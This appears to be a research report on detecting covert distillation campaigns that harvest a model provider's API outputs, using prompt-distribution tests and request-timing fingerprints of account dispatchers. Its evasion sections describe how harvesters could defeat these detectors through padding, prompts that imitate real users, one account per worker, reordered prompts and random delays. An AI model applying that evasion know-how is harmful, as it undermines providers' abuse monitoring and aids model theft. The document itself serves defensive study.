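### Why the threshold has to come from whole weeks

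A standard way to set a threshold is to shuffle the data, which removes any real links between accounts, and see how high the score gets by chance. Khilar found that this sets the threshold too low because it also removes the real links between ordinary accounts, which follow the same news, sit the same exams and copy prompts from one another. In one simulation, a threshold set by resampling individual accounts led to false alarms in 31% of campaign-free windows, while one set by resampling whole windows did so in 0.6%.

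This is why the detector takes its threshold from whole past weeks, as in the MMD re-test. The threshold is the score that only 1% of those past windows exceeded. One version uses the previous eight weeks and another uses all earlier weeks. Either way, the past weeks must be free of campaigns, and a campaign that grows slowly enough can raise the threshold used to detect it.

### The benign-coordination barrier

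When thresholds are set on real weeks, a campaign has to look more unusual than any group of ordinary users that week to be noticed. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier, and it is the central idea of the study. For example, if the most distinctive ordinary group is a class revising for a chemistry exam, a threshold low enough to catch a less distinctive campaign will also flag the class.

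The barrier therefore depends on the provider's customers as much as on the harvester. In a simulation with queries to an image classifier, a detector that had caught every campaign caught none when each window also contained one tight group of ten ordinary accounts. These groups had concentrations of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the attacks.

In theory, the barrier should also rise with the number of customers. If a week contains ν independent groups of ordinary users and the provider accepts a false alarm in a share α of weeks, a campaign must reach a score that only a fraction −ln(1 − α)/ν of ordinary groups exceed to be detected. With α at 1%, that fraction is about one in 10,000 when ν is 100, and one in a million when ν is 10,000.

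Contrary to this prediction, the two-scale score's threshold stayed roughly flat as the population grew from 250 accounts to 10,000. This is only limited reassurance, because no single week of WildChat had that many accounts and Khilar had to combine accounts from different weeks of the year. Combining weeks breaks up most groups of people who were asking about the same thing at the same time.

A provider can measure how coordinated its own users are by dividing the table's largest eigenvalue in real weeks by its value after shuffling prompts across accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean no more coordination than chance. In a version of the table that ignores how unusual each account is on its own, the ratio was 1.14 in the weeks used for development and 2.22 in the later test weeks. Because the ratio changed this much within the same chat service, a provider would need to repeat the measurement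 over time.

"Distinctive" here means distinctive by the detector's own score. A different score could rank the chemistry class below the campaign, so detectors don't all fail in the same cases. The next detector compares something different, which lets it succeed in a case where the first one failed.

### How padding hides a campaign, and how hollowing finds it again

Padding means mixing ordinary prompts into harvesting traffic. When half of each colluder's prompts came from real users, the two-scale test's detection rate on the development weeks fell from 85% to 21%. At three-quarters padding it fell to zero, even when the threshold was chosen afterwards to favor the test.

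Padding works because the first table depends on the size of each account's deviation. Suppose each of 50 colluders deviates from normal traffic by 8 units in the direction of maths and by 1 unit in a direction of its own. Leaving out the division by r, the entry for any two of them is 8 × 8 = 64, and the group's eigenvalue is 49 × 64 + 65, or about 3,200. A single ordinary user who asks only about chemistry and deviates by 40 units produces an eigenvalue of 40² = 1,600, so the campaign ranks first.

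Now the colluders replace half of their prompts with ordinary ones, and their maths deviation drops from 8 units to 4. The entry for each pair falls from 64 to 16, and the group's eigenvalue falls to about 800. The chemistry enthusiast then ranks first, so the detector selects the wrong account.

The colluders still deviate in the same direction, though. Khilar's repair, called hollowing, compares only directions. It subtracts the average deviation of all accounts that week, sets the diagonal of the table to zero, and replaces every other entry with the cosine of the angle between the two deviations:

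R(a, b) = y_a · y_b / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖) for a ≠ b.

In the example, the cosine between two colluders is 64/65 = 0.98 without padding and 16/17 = 0.94 with it. The group's eigenvalue hardly changes, going from about 48 to 46. The chemistry enthusiast no longer counts at all, because the diagonal is zero and nobody else deviates in that direction. (Real prompts are noisier than this. In the larger test populations, the average cosine between colluders was between 0.49 and 0.61.)

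Subtracting the week's average also reduces false alarms. Without that step, anything that shifted everyone's topics in the same week looked like coordination, and the false-alarm rate was 8.4%.

Hollowing needs a fairly large group of accounts, since a group's eigenvalue can't exceed the number of accounts minus one. When a harmless run through a maths benchmark was split over ten accounts, the hollowed detector flagged it every time in the later test weeks, but it flagged only 34% of runs split over three. The two-scale test flagged about 87% of both. The older test, or a test of each account on its own, is therefore better suited to catching a harvester with three busy accounts.

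A third detector covers the case where an ordinary group has the largest eigenvalue and the campaign has the second or third largest. It takes a group of suspects from each of up to 20 eigenvectors of the hollowed table and reports the group with the highest two-scale score. Testing more groups makes the detector more likely to find the campaign, but also makes a high score by chance more likely, so its threshold has to be higher.

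### The test on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar designed hollowing and the third detector after seeing results on the 24 development weeks, so the results on those weeks are optimistic. To get a fairer figure, Khilar froze the whole procedure, wrote down 13 predictions, and ran it once on 17 later weeks of WildChat, from May to September 2024. The detectors learned only from the 31 weeks before that.

The main run used windows of 64 to 252 accounts. Khilar repeated it with a second embedding model, and again on all accounts that sent at least five prompts in a week (260 to 469 accounts).

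| Setting | Measure | Two-scale | Hollowed | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| | Maths campaign caught | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| | Half-padded campaign caught | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Second embedding model | False alarms | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| | Maths campaign caught | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| | Half-padded campaign caught | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Whole weeks | False alarms | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
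| | Maths campaign caught | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| | Half-padded campaign caught | 0% | 96% | 0% |

In the main setting, the hollowed detector caught between 50% and 57% of padded campaigns, depending on which prompts the campaign drew. Across all three settings it caught 50–96%, while the other two detectors caught none. The third detector had caught 36–42% of padded campaigns on the development weeks, so its drop to zero shows how much the results from those weeks overstated its performance.

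The false-alarm rates are less precise than they look because windows from the same week share many users, so precision depends on the number of weeks. On the development weeks, the hollowed detector raised no false alarms in 960 windows. If the windows were independent, the true rate would almost certainly be below 0.3%, but with only 24 weeks it could be as high as 12%. In the main run of the frozen test, the rate of just under 2% came from two or three of the 17 weeks.

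With a false alarm rate of 2% a week, about a quarter of campaign-free runs produced at least one false alarm within 16 weeks. Khilar also tried a rule that adds up evidence from week to week and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. With that rule, the two-scale test typically took three weeks to catch the maths campaign, instead of the one week it took with the ordinary rule. There is no such figure yet for the hollowed detector.

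The simulation may have made padded campaigns easier for the hollowed detector to catch. In another campaign, the colluders sent only random prompts from real users. The detector never flagged this campaign, but scored it higher than a campaign-free window 88% of the time. It apparently picked up some of the difference between a real person, who has favourite subjects, and an account filled with prompts from many people, which has none. That difference could have pushed some padded campaigns over the threshold. A test in which each colluder copied a whole week of one real user's prompts would show whether it did.

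None of this distinguishes a harvester from a legitimate team evaluating a model with the same kind of questions. Campaigns made from broad, everyday prompts, such as Alpaca's, were nearly undetectable even without padding. A relay that forwards real users' requests might be just as hard to detect.

### An alarm names only some of the accounts

When the two-scale test detected a campaign, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12–31% of all the colluders, or 6 to 16 accounts in a campaign of 50. The detector keeps only the accounts with the largest eigenvector weights, so it inevitably misses some. A provider that banned every flagged account would ban few innocent users but leave the harvester with at least 34 of the 50 accounts. Khilar's later paper on timing cites this gap as a reason to look for evidence beyond the prompts.

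The hollowed detector seems to identify more of the colluding accounts. In a variant of the frozen test where five accounts had the most distinctive prompts, it flagged 49–59% of the other 45 accounts.

### What happens in larger populations

To test the detectors when colluders are rarer, Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 prompts and increased the number of ordinary accounts. The rates in the table use thresholds set afterwards, with knowledge of which windows were clean. A real provider couldn't do this, so it should expect worse results.

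| Accounts in total | Colluders' share | Two-scale | Up to 20 groups | Up to 20 groups, half-padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The two-scale test fails here because it examines the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave it the true list of colluders, they scored above the threshold at every population size. But the test normally scores only the top-ranked group, and as the population grew, groups of ordinary users ranked above the colluders. Hollowing alone doesn't solve this, because the hollowed detector also examines only the top group. It found almost nothing at 2,500 accounts and above.

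Looking at up to 20 groups helps a lot in the table, but only with those ideal thresholds. With the best threshold a provider could actually set, the third detector caught 53–100% of unpadded campaigns and 3–10% of padded ones in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, and raised false alarms 5% of the time. Khilar found no usable detector for populations where colluders make up 2.5% of accounts or less.

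Real campaigns are probably well below that share. Even 3,500 accounts would be only 0.35% of a million. Splitting the population into small batches doesn't help if the colluders end up in different ones. In 352 tests with a single colluder per batch, no detector caught anything. First narrowing the population by some other sign, such as a shared proxy service, might raise the share enough for the detectors to work, provided the remaining ordinary customers aren't too similar.

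The data also leave out some of the hardest cases. WildChat is consumer chat, and business API traffic could be more coordinated or less. A network address is a poor substitute for an account, since people in an office can share one address and one person can use several. The whole-week test also dropped anyone with fewer than five prompts. The users in OpenAI's July case sent about four prompts each over two days, so if that was all they sent that week, the test would have dropped them before the detector ran.

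### Starting from accounts the provider already knows

The hollowed table may be more useful once a provider has identified part of a campaign by other means, such as a shared payment card. The provider can then use the table to find other accounts that deviate in the same direction as the known ones. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, Khilar started from 30% of the colluding accounts, added the 50 accounts most similar to them, and recovered 96–100% of the campaign.

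Searching from the right accounts worked far better than the blind search at the same sizes, and the theory makes the reason fairly clear. A blind search has to distinguish the campaign's pattern from all the chance patterns that a large population produces, so the signal it needs grows with the square root of the number of accounts. Starting from the right accounts avoids this problem. With 10,000 accounts, a blind search needs a signal roughly 100 times stronger.

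The conditions were favourable, however. Khilar again set the thresholds knowing the answer, and also knew the campaign's size. A provider wouldn't know whether to add 50 accounts or 5,000. The populations also combined accounts from different weeks, which removed many of the ordinary groups that could have been mistaken for the campaign.

The recovery rate also doesn't count innocent accounts. The search started from 15 of the 50 colluders, which left 35 to find. If none of the 50 added accounts was among those 15, at least 15 of the added accounts (30%) belonged to ordinary users. That error rate is acceptable for a list that an investigator will check against payment and network records, but much too high for automatic bans.

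## What does the timing of requests across accounts add?

Khilar found in the study of query monitoring that a test based on prompts may flag only a minority of a campaign's accounts. In a second study, from November 2026, Khilar ignored the prompts and used only the time each request arrived and the time its answer ended.

Request times are informative because software, called the dispatcher, has to assign each request to an account. The dispatcher may be a single line of code that steps through a list. It can connect accounts that have nothing else in common, such as accounts stolen from different people. The coordinated timing that Anthropic noticed among DeepSeek's accounts may have come from a shared dispatcher.

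### Workers and dispatchers

A harvesting script usually runs several workers at once. Each worker runs a closed loop, in which it sends a request, waits for the whole answer, and stores it before sending the next request. A relay usually runs an open loop, forwarding its customers' requests as they come in without waiting for earlier answers. In a closed loop, the end of one request triggers the start of another, often on a different account, and the provider's logs contain both times.

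The table lists the common dispatchers and the patterns they leave.

| Dispatcher | How it chooses an account | Pattern in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rotation | All workers take the next account from one list | Accounts take turns, and activity moves along the list like a wave |
| Separate rotations | Each worker goes through the list on its own | Accounts take turns, and each one hands over to the same next account |
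| Random choice | Any account, for each request | Accounts take turns in no fixed order |
| Holding | A worker keeps an account for a while, then changes | Accounts take turns, but only over periods longer than the hold |
| One account per worker | A worker never changes account | None |
| Relay, random choice | Any account, as users' requests arrive | None |
| Relay, rotation | The next account on the list, as users' requests arrive | A wave, but no turn-taking |

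Dispatchers are ordinary software. Khilar notes that users of open-source AI tools ask for rotation so that they don't run into request limits.

### The occupancy ratio

Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts through one rotation. Every answer takes four seconds, and each worker sends its next request as soon as the last one is answered. Each account is then busy a fifth of the time, and exactly eight accounts are busy at any moment.

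Forty unrelated users, each busy a fifth of the time, would also average eight busy accounts at a time. But the number would usually vary between about 3 and 13, because nothing makes one user stop when another starts.

The occupancy ratio R measures this difference:

R = Var(N) / Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i and N is the total for the group. An account that is busy a fifth of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the 40 variances add up to 6.4. For the unrelated users, the variance of the total is also 6.4, and R is 1. For the workers, the total never varies, so R is 0.

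Real workers pause between requests, so their total varies a little. If each worker is waiting for an answer a share p of the time, and the dispatcher chooses among M accounts at random, then

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M).

With p = 0.8 and 40 accounts, R is about 0.2. The formula for R depends on how busy the workers are but not on how many there are.

R rises above 1 when accounts tend to be busy at the same times. On one hosting platform, 16 accounts each sent exactly 273 requests in an hour, each account to a different model, and their R was 10.8. Someone was probably comparing the models by sending each prompt to all 16 at once.

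Unrelated people also become busy together, for example when the working day starts. Khilar divides time into blocks of, say, 20 seconds and subtracts each block's average to remove such slow changes. A busy server also slows everyone's answers at once. That can push R up and make unrelated accounts look synchronised, but it can't make them look as if they are taking turns.

### Counting the workers

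By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number of things in a system equals their arrival rate times their average stay. If a group of accounts sends 2 requests a second, and each worker takes 4 seconds to get an answer and pause before its next request, there must be 2 × 4 = 8 workers.

The provider knows how long answers take but can't directly measure how long a worker pauses after each one, because the worker's next request may come from another account. Khilar estimates the pauses from the extra requests that start shortly after answers end. If the group starts more requests than usual about one second after an answer ends, its workers probably pause for about a second.

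In two live tests, the estimated number of workers was within 0.4 of the true number for all ten groups whose workers were always busy and used no tricks. The estimate was less accurate for other groups: it was 9.1 for eight workers that added random delays, and about 9 for six workers that sent every request through two accounts and kept the first answer.

The number of workers limits how many answers a campaign can collect. Eight workers that each take four seconds per request can collect at most 172,800 answers a day, whether they share 40 accounts or 4,000.

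### The wave behind a shared rotation

In the example with eight workers, a request goes out every half second. The second account on the list starts half a second after the first, so their 4-second requests overlap for 3.5 seconds. The ninth starts just as the first finishes. At any moment, the busy accounts are eight neighbours on the list, and this group moves through the whole list every 20 seconds.

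The provider doesn't have the list, but it can calculate how strongly the activity of each pair of accounts is correlated. If two accounts are d places apart and are both busy for a share b of the time, their correlation is

c(d) = (b − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is now the share of time that each account is busy. Immediate neighbours overlap for 3.5 seconds in every 20, so b is 0.175 and the correlation is (0.175 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.84. Accounts eight or more places apart, in either direction round the list, are never busy together, and their correlation is −0.25.

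In live tests, the correlations differed from the predicted ones by a root mean square of only 0.015 to 0.020. The predictions used the measured answer times and the delays between visits, with nothing adjusted to improve the fit.

The correlations also show the order of the list. The two leading eigenvectors of the correlation table give each account a pair of coordinates, and plotting these places the accounts around a circle in the order the dispatcher uses them. In one test among 742 accounts, Khilar recovered all 40 accounts of a rotation in the right order. An investigator could use the order to predict which account the campaign will use next after a ban.

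Even when there is no wave because each worker keeps its own place in the list, a worker that finishes on account 17 always moves to account 18. The provider can therefore look for pairs of accounts in which one regularly starts just after the other ends.

### Tests on a live server

Khilar combined these measures in a classifier that checks first for a wave, then for fixed successors, and then for turn-taking. A wave or a fixed successor counts only if it is more than six standard deviations from what chance would produce. The classifier estimates this chance baseline by shifting each account's timeline by a random amount, which keeps the account's own rhythm but removes any link to the other accounts. The baseline for R comes from random groups of ordinary users.

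The tests used a small language model on one graphics card, with simulated customers. The classifier labelled all 12 groups correctly in one run and 11 of 12 when the server was overloaded. In the one error, it mistook a relay that chose accounts at random for accounts that were busy at the same moments.

The scoring was somewhat generous because it accepted the classifier's label of "holding" for a dispatcher that always picks the least busy account. The label still describes that dispatcher's behaviour reasonably well, since about 85% of its follow-up requests returned to the same account.

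A later run added five dispatchers that were new to the classifier, and it flagged all five. The run also revealed a simple new sign of a dispatcher. Some dispatchers change accounts when the provider refuses a request for exceeding a quota. After such a refusal, another account in the group started a request within 0.3 seconds far more often than its usual rate would predict. The provider knows exactly when to check for this because it issues the refusals.

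### From a few known accounts to the rest

The most useful application starts from accounts that the provider has already linked to distillation, as with the search by prompt content. Khilar scores every other active account in three ways:

1. Is it busy when the known accounts are idle?
2. Do its requests start within a second of their answers ending, or the other way round?
3. Is it busy at the same moments as they are?

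The best score depends on the dispatcher, which the provider doesn't know. So the method hides one known account at a time, checks how highly each score ranks it, and uses the score that does best.

The table shows how well the method ranked 742 accounts after 20 minutes, starting from a fifth of each group. AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a campaign account ranks above an unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Khilar finalized the method before this test.

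| Dispatcher | AUC for the remaining accounts |
|---|---|
| Legitimate company, random choice | 1.00 |
| Each request sent through two accounts | 0.98 |
| Random choice | 0.92–0.95 |
| Account chosen by a code computed from the task | 0.94 |
| Change of account after a refusal | 0.79–0.81 |
| Account held for 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |
| Shared rotation | 0.72 |

The method works poorly on a shared rotation because each account is linked mainly to its neighbours on the list, and most of those neighbours may not be known accounts. In an earlier test, it failed completely (0.5) on agents that kept one account for a whole multi-step task.

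A ranking with a high AUC can still place many unrelated accounts near the top. In that earlier test, random choice had an AUC of 0.97 among 703 accounts. But when Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the campaign had, only 72% of them belonged to it. An AUC of 0.97 means the average campaign account ranks below 3% of the unrelated ones. That is about 20 accounts in this test but would be 30,000 among a million, so a large provider would have to narrow the search first.

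The method is at least fast enough to be useful. Khilar, citing Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), reports that the company's classifiers often ban an account within two hours of its joining a campaign. A 20-minute search could therefore find related accounts before the operator notices the first ban. Anthropic's post also gives early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

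### Three hours of production traffic

Simulated customers may be easier than real ones to tell apart from a campaign. Khilar therefore used three separate hours from the hosting-platform records that Nixon and colleagues released, which include start and end times. Khilar used one hour for development and did not open the other two until the code was final. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts with at least ten requests.

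That minimum excludes slow campaigns. At the average rates that Anthropic's figures imply, Alibaba's accounts at their peak (about 36 requests an hour) and Zhipu's (about 12) would have met it, but the accounts in Moonshot's relay (fewer than six requests a day) would not.

The records contain no known campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups to each hour. The classifier labelled 10 of the 11 correctly every time. For two of those ten, the correct label was "none" because timing shouldn't be able to detect them. The remaining error was fairly mild, since the classifier flagged the group but labelled accounts held for 60 seconds as randomly chosen. The classifier left at least 96% of random groups of real accounts unflagged.

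Finding the rest of a group from a fifth of its accounts also worked about as well as it had on the test server. The AUC was 0.94–1.00 for the four kinds of dispatcher where it had been at least 0.92 there.

The search also found what look like two real relays. In the development hour, a scan of all 3,014 accounts picked out 46 that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests, nearly all to the same model. If a dispatcher had chosen among them at random, the counts would probably have ranged from about 160 to 215. A rotation gives every account the same number, give or take one, so the counts are good independent evidence for the wave the scan detected.

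The second group had 56 accounts with 167 to 175 completed requests each. The planned scan missed it, and Khilar found it only by searching the 867 busier accounts afterwards. Nobody outside the platform knows who runs either group. Nixon and colleagues had noticed that many users of one popular model became active at the same time, and suggested that someone might be using several accounts to stay within the platform's limits.

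Searching without any known accounts failed for the simulated rotations. The planned scan didn't find the one hidden among all the accounts in any of the three hours. Khilar gives an approximate formula for how long such a search needs:

T = κ² N τ / θ²,

where N is the number of accounts, θ is the strength of the wave, τ is how long an account's activity stays correlated with itself (about five seconds here), and κ is a correction for the differences between real accounts. Twice as many accounts take twice as long, and a wave half as strong takes four times as long.

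The κ estimated from simulated customers was 1.9, but the value required for production traffic was about 3.2, which makes the search 2.8 times longer. At 3.2, the formula gives a search time of 59 minutes for the first relay, and the scan found it at 60. The formula gives 102 minutes for the second, so a one-hour scan should indeed have missed it. Among 100,000 accounts, a relay as strong as the first would take about 33 hours to find. This estimate is rough because κ comes from a single simulated group.

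The usual alarm threshold, a wave score of 6, also did not carry over. Among random groups of busy accounts, the top 1% of scores began at about 3 in one hour and 6.7 in another, so 6 was very strict for the first hour and too low for the second. Providers would have to set thresholds from their own past traffic, as with the prompt tests.

Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment, and 52 of 68 held. On the two unopened hours of production traffic, 10 of 16 held, compared with 42 of 52 in the other experiments. Most of the predictions that failed on production traffic were about the search without known accounts.

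### Testing a link by delaying answers

A provider that suspects two sets of accounts belong together can test the link by secretly choosing at random, for each request, whether to end the answer 150 milliseconds late. If the same worker sends its next request through another account, that request will also arrive late when it follows a delayed answer.

The provider can then reshuffle the coin flips many times and count how often chance alone produces such a large difference. This gives an exact p-value without assumptions about how customers behave. The test linked the two halves of every group of closed-loop workers that changed accounts with each request and added no random delays, at the smallest p-value the reshuffling allowed (0.0005). It did not link the halves of the relays, which don't wait for one answer before sending the next request. None of the 50 comparison groups of ordinary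 users in either of the first two runs had a p-value below 0.01.

A client could easily notice a 150-millisecond gap at the end of an answer and correct for it. Spreading the delay over the whole answer made the result of the coin flip almost impossible to detect. But a client could still defeat the test by adding random delays of a few seconds between its own requests, so the test works best on operators who aren't expecting it.

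### What hiding from timing costs

Khilar simulated a harvester who had 40 accounts and knew about all the passive tests, then mixed the simulated requests into real production traffic to measure how much a harvester gives up to evade detection.

Random delays of even up to 30 seconds did not hide a shared rotation. They left the order of the accounts unchanged, so neighbours on the list still tended to be busy at similar times. With eight workers, those delays also cut the campaign's throughput by about half. Much shorter delays did weaken the search from known accounts, lowering its AUC from 0.91–0.97 to 0.69 for the rotation.

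Giving each worker its own account hides the campaign from timing tests, because the accounts then behave exactly like unrelated customers who each run one script. Any timing test that wrongly flags at most 1% of such customers will therefore catch at most 1% of such campaigns. The same applies to a relay whose requests arrive at random and go to random accounts.

The cost depends on the provider's quotas and on how many workers the harvester can run.

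| Workers | Quota per account | Throughput kept, compared with a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 requests a minute | 98–106% |
| 8 | 3 requests a minute | 55–61% |
| 40 | 3 requests a minute | 83–87% |

If eight workers use one account each, the other 32 accounts are idle. At three requests a minute per account, the eight can send at most 24 requests a minute, however quickly the answers come back. With 40 workers, every account is in use again and most of the loss disappears.

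Extra workers are cheap to run in software. They become expensive only if a provider limits how many requests an organisation can run at once, or if every active account needs its own network address. Some operators can evidently afford that, since Anthropic described a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

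Using fewer accounts also makes each one easier to judge by its prompts. If 100,000 prompts go through 8 accounts instead of 40, each account sends 12,500 instead of 2,500. In Khilar's model, the evidence from an account's prompts grows with the square root of their number, so it would be about 2.2 times as strong. This helps little against a harvester whose prompts look like ordinary users' prompts.

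### A company that looks the same

Timing can show that accounts share a system, but not what the system is for. In Khilar's tests, the classifier gave the legitimate company the same label as a campaign that chose accounts at random, and the search from known accounts ranked the company's remaining accounts perfectly.

A search by timing is therefore only as reliable as the suspicion it starts from. If the first accounts belong to an innocent company, the search will find the rest of that company's accounts. Khilar recommends starting only from an alarm specific to extraction, and using the results to guide investigators rather than to ban accounts automatically.

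A provider can easily rule out some of these cases because it already knows which accounts share a billing organisation. Resellers, services that combine many customers' requests, and teams that share credentials are harder to rule out because they can run one dispatcher across accounts with no other visible connection.

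## How can the fingerprints be evaded, and what does evasion cost?

A harvester who knows about these tests can mix ordinary prompts into the traffic, make the harvesting prompts resemble ordinary ones, forward real people's requests, or build up so slowly that the provider's baseline comes to include the campaign's traffic. Each of these methods weakens at least some detectors. The harvester loses anywhere from almost nothing to most of the training value, depending largely on how much the student model still has to learn.

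### The price of padding

Padding uses up requests. To find out how much that matters, Khilar trained a student model on the prompts and answers that each simulated campaign would have collected. The student was SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters and solved 3.5% of 400 GSM8K maths problems before training. The table shows how many percentage points its score rose after training.

| Requests | Gain without padding | Gain when half the prompts are padding | Share of gain lost |
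|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 48% |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 24% |

The ordinary prompts taught the student almost no maths, so a padded campaign taught it about as much as an unpadded one half the size. A harvester can therefore make up the loss by sending roughly twice as many requests. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, puts the price of a few thousand API queries at tens of dollars, or about one cent each. At that price, hiding 3,000 useful prompts among 3,000 ordinary ones costs an extra $30. Adding an ordinary prompt for each of the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign would cost about $1.5 million. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, because the price depends on the length of each exchange. A company that trains large models could probably afford it.

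Accounts and time may be harder to get. If each account can send no more requests than an ordinary user's, doubling the number of requests takes twice as many accounts or twice as many weeks, and a longer campaign gives the provider more chances to notice it.

The harvester cares how much the student has learned by the time the provider raises an alarm. At 1,640 requests a week, Khilar's detectors typically caught the unpadded maths campaign in its first week. By then the student had already gained 8.8 points, more than half of what it gained from 10,000 requests.

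Padding greatly delayed detection by the two-scale test, which raised no alarm within 16 weeks in most runs on the later, unseen weeks. But it backfired against the hollowed detector, which typically still caught the campaign in the first week, when the student had gained only 5.6 points.

A harvester who knows a detector's formula may be able to evade it without padding. When Khilar chose and ordered the maths prompts to keep the two-scale score low, the detection rate fell from 80% to 31%. The prompts were all still maths problems, so the student model would probably have learned almost as much from them.

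### When stealth is free

These drawbacks disappear if the student already has the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a slightly larger model, solved about a third of the GSM8K problems before training. It gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and 8.6 from 900. Replacing half the prompts with ordinary ones gave gains of 9.8 and 10.1 points, so padding did not measurably reduce the improvement.

Khilar calls this the elicitation regime. The student can already solve many of the problems and needs about a hundred examples, mostly to learn the expected answer format. SmolLM2 was in the extraction regime, where the student lacks the skill and keeps improving with more useful examples.

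A harvester in the elicitation regime also leaves very little to detect. If it spreads a hundred prompts over 50 accounts, each account sends about two, and Khilar's whole-week test ignored accounts with fewer than five prompts.

Other research has found both patterns. In *LoRi* (2026), which distils written reasoning into a few internal steps, accuracy levelled off after about 128 training examples for every size of model tested. But in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a student's score on chemistry tasks rose from 19.3 to 32.5 as the training set grew from 50,000 to 360,000 examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) also reports steady improvement from more reasoning examples, even when the researchers picked them at random.

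The methods and tasks differ too much to say which regime is more common. The extraction regime probably better describes the largest alleged campaigns, since a company has little reason to collect tens of millions of exchanges if the first hundred teach its model everything. A small developer who only wants a capable open model to answer in a certain style may be in the elicitation regime, and prompt-based detection would then give the provider almost no protection.

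### Imitating ordinary users

A harvester can also choose harvesting prompts that look more ordinary, instead of adding ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues tested this with an attack on a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When attack prompts made up 5% of the traffic window, adapting them to resemble organic ones cut MMD's detection rate from 84% to 70%. It also cut the student's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. Guessing would get about 50%, so the student lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. Another way of adapting the prompts reduced accuracy by about the same amount but lowered detection only to 78%.

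Neither version helped once attack prompts reached 10% of the window, because MMD still detected every such window. The benefit at 5% is uncertain. If each detection rate comes from the usual 50 windows, the drop from 84% to 70% is a difference of seven windows, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

In theory, for any given share of useful prompts, the hardest campaign to detect consists of prompts that real users wrote, with the useful ones appearing more often than they do in ordinary traffic. Khilar built a covert campaign this way from WildChat, with half the prompts about maths and half about other things.

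Khilar's pool contained only 2,933 real maths prompts, so a campaign of 10,000 requests had to repeat them, and the student model improved no more than it had with 3,000 requests.

A harvester could try to generate the missing prompts. Khilar had a small language model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users, but a classifier could still tell the rewrites from real prompts almost every time. Only 395 of 5,000 passed as user-written. Khilar then reweighted the rewrites to match real prompts as closely as possible. This produced the most useful campaign that escaped every detector, but it was statistically equivalent to only about 151 different prompts.

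The table compares these campaigns at 3,000 requests. The detection rates are for the hollowed detector in windows of up to a few hundred accounts.

| Campaign | Student's gain in points | Share of the full gain | Weekly detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths dataset, undisguised | 10.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Maths dataset, half padding | 7.6 | 73% | 50–57% |
| Rewritten in users' style | 4.4 | 42% | About 0% |
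| Real users' prompts, half of them maths | 2.2 | 21% | 4% |

Accounts that each imitate a real user convincingly can still make the whole population look unusual. In one variant, each colluding account copied a real user who mostly asked about maths, but replaced that user's problems with rewritten ones. The student gained 3.5 points from 1,891 requests, and the detectors that score individual prompts missed the campaign. Simply measuring how many accounts were mostly about maths caught it 58% of the time, because only 0.25% of ordinary accounts were. Khilar calculates that if a provider could classify every account correctly, a harvester could hide only about 14 of these imitators among 100,000 accounts for twelve weeks.

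Disguising the prompts doesn't hide the software that sends them. In Khilar's timing study, a campaign with almost undetectable prompts was still exposed if its workers rotated through a shared pool of accounts, but not if each worker kept its own account.

### How far the cost figures reach

Khilar reports that every campaign that evaded all the detectors kept at most 42% of the detectable campaign's gain. This result comes from one student model and one benchmark, averaged over two training runs. The difference between gains of 10.4 and 4.4 points is 24 of the 400 test problems, which is probably too many to be chance. The difference between 4.4 and 2.2 is only nine problems and could easily be chance. So evading the detectors meant a much smaller gain in this experiment, but the 42% is a rough figure.

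Real harvesters would probably lose less by evading detection than Khilar's experiment suggests. Khilar took the answers to the dataset prompts from the dataset and the answers to real users' prompts from old ChatGPT replies in WildChat, rather than querying a live teacher. Some of the difference in what the student learned may therefore come from the quality or format of the answers. In a real campaign, the same teacher would answer both kinds of prompt.

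The model that wrote the imitation prompts was also weak, with only 1.5 billion parameters. Anyone harvesting a frontier model can use a much better model to write the prompts, and could probably produce far more than 395 convincing ones out of 5,000.

Detection was easier in the experiment, however, than it would be for a provider, because colluding accounts were far more common. A harvester hidden among a million accounts might escape these tests without disguising anything. It would have to accept the drawbacks of disguising its prompts only if the provider had a test that works at that scale or had already narrowed the search to a small group of accounts.

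Better detectors could make evasion harder again. All of Khilar's prompt tests used closely related embedding models, and no detector used the classifier that reliably recognised the rewrites.

### What no test of prompts can do

One limit on any detector is the bound α/π from the start of this report, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate and π is the share of campaign-free weeks in which an innocent group's traffic has the campaign's distribution.

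Suppose α is 1% and π is 20%. In 1,000 campaign-free weeks, the provider accepts at most 10 false alarms, and the innocent group is present in 200 of those weeks. Even if all 10 alarms fall in those 200 weeks, the test flags the group only 5% of the time. A week with the campaign looks statistically the same as a week with the group, so the test catches the campaign at most 5% of the time.

The bound is uninformative if the innocent group is very rare. With π at 0.5%, α/π is 200%, which rules nothing out. The bound also requires that the two distributions match exactly and that the group is independent of everything else that happens that week.

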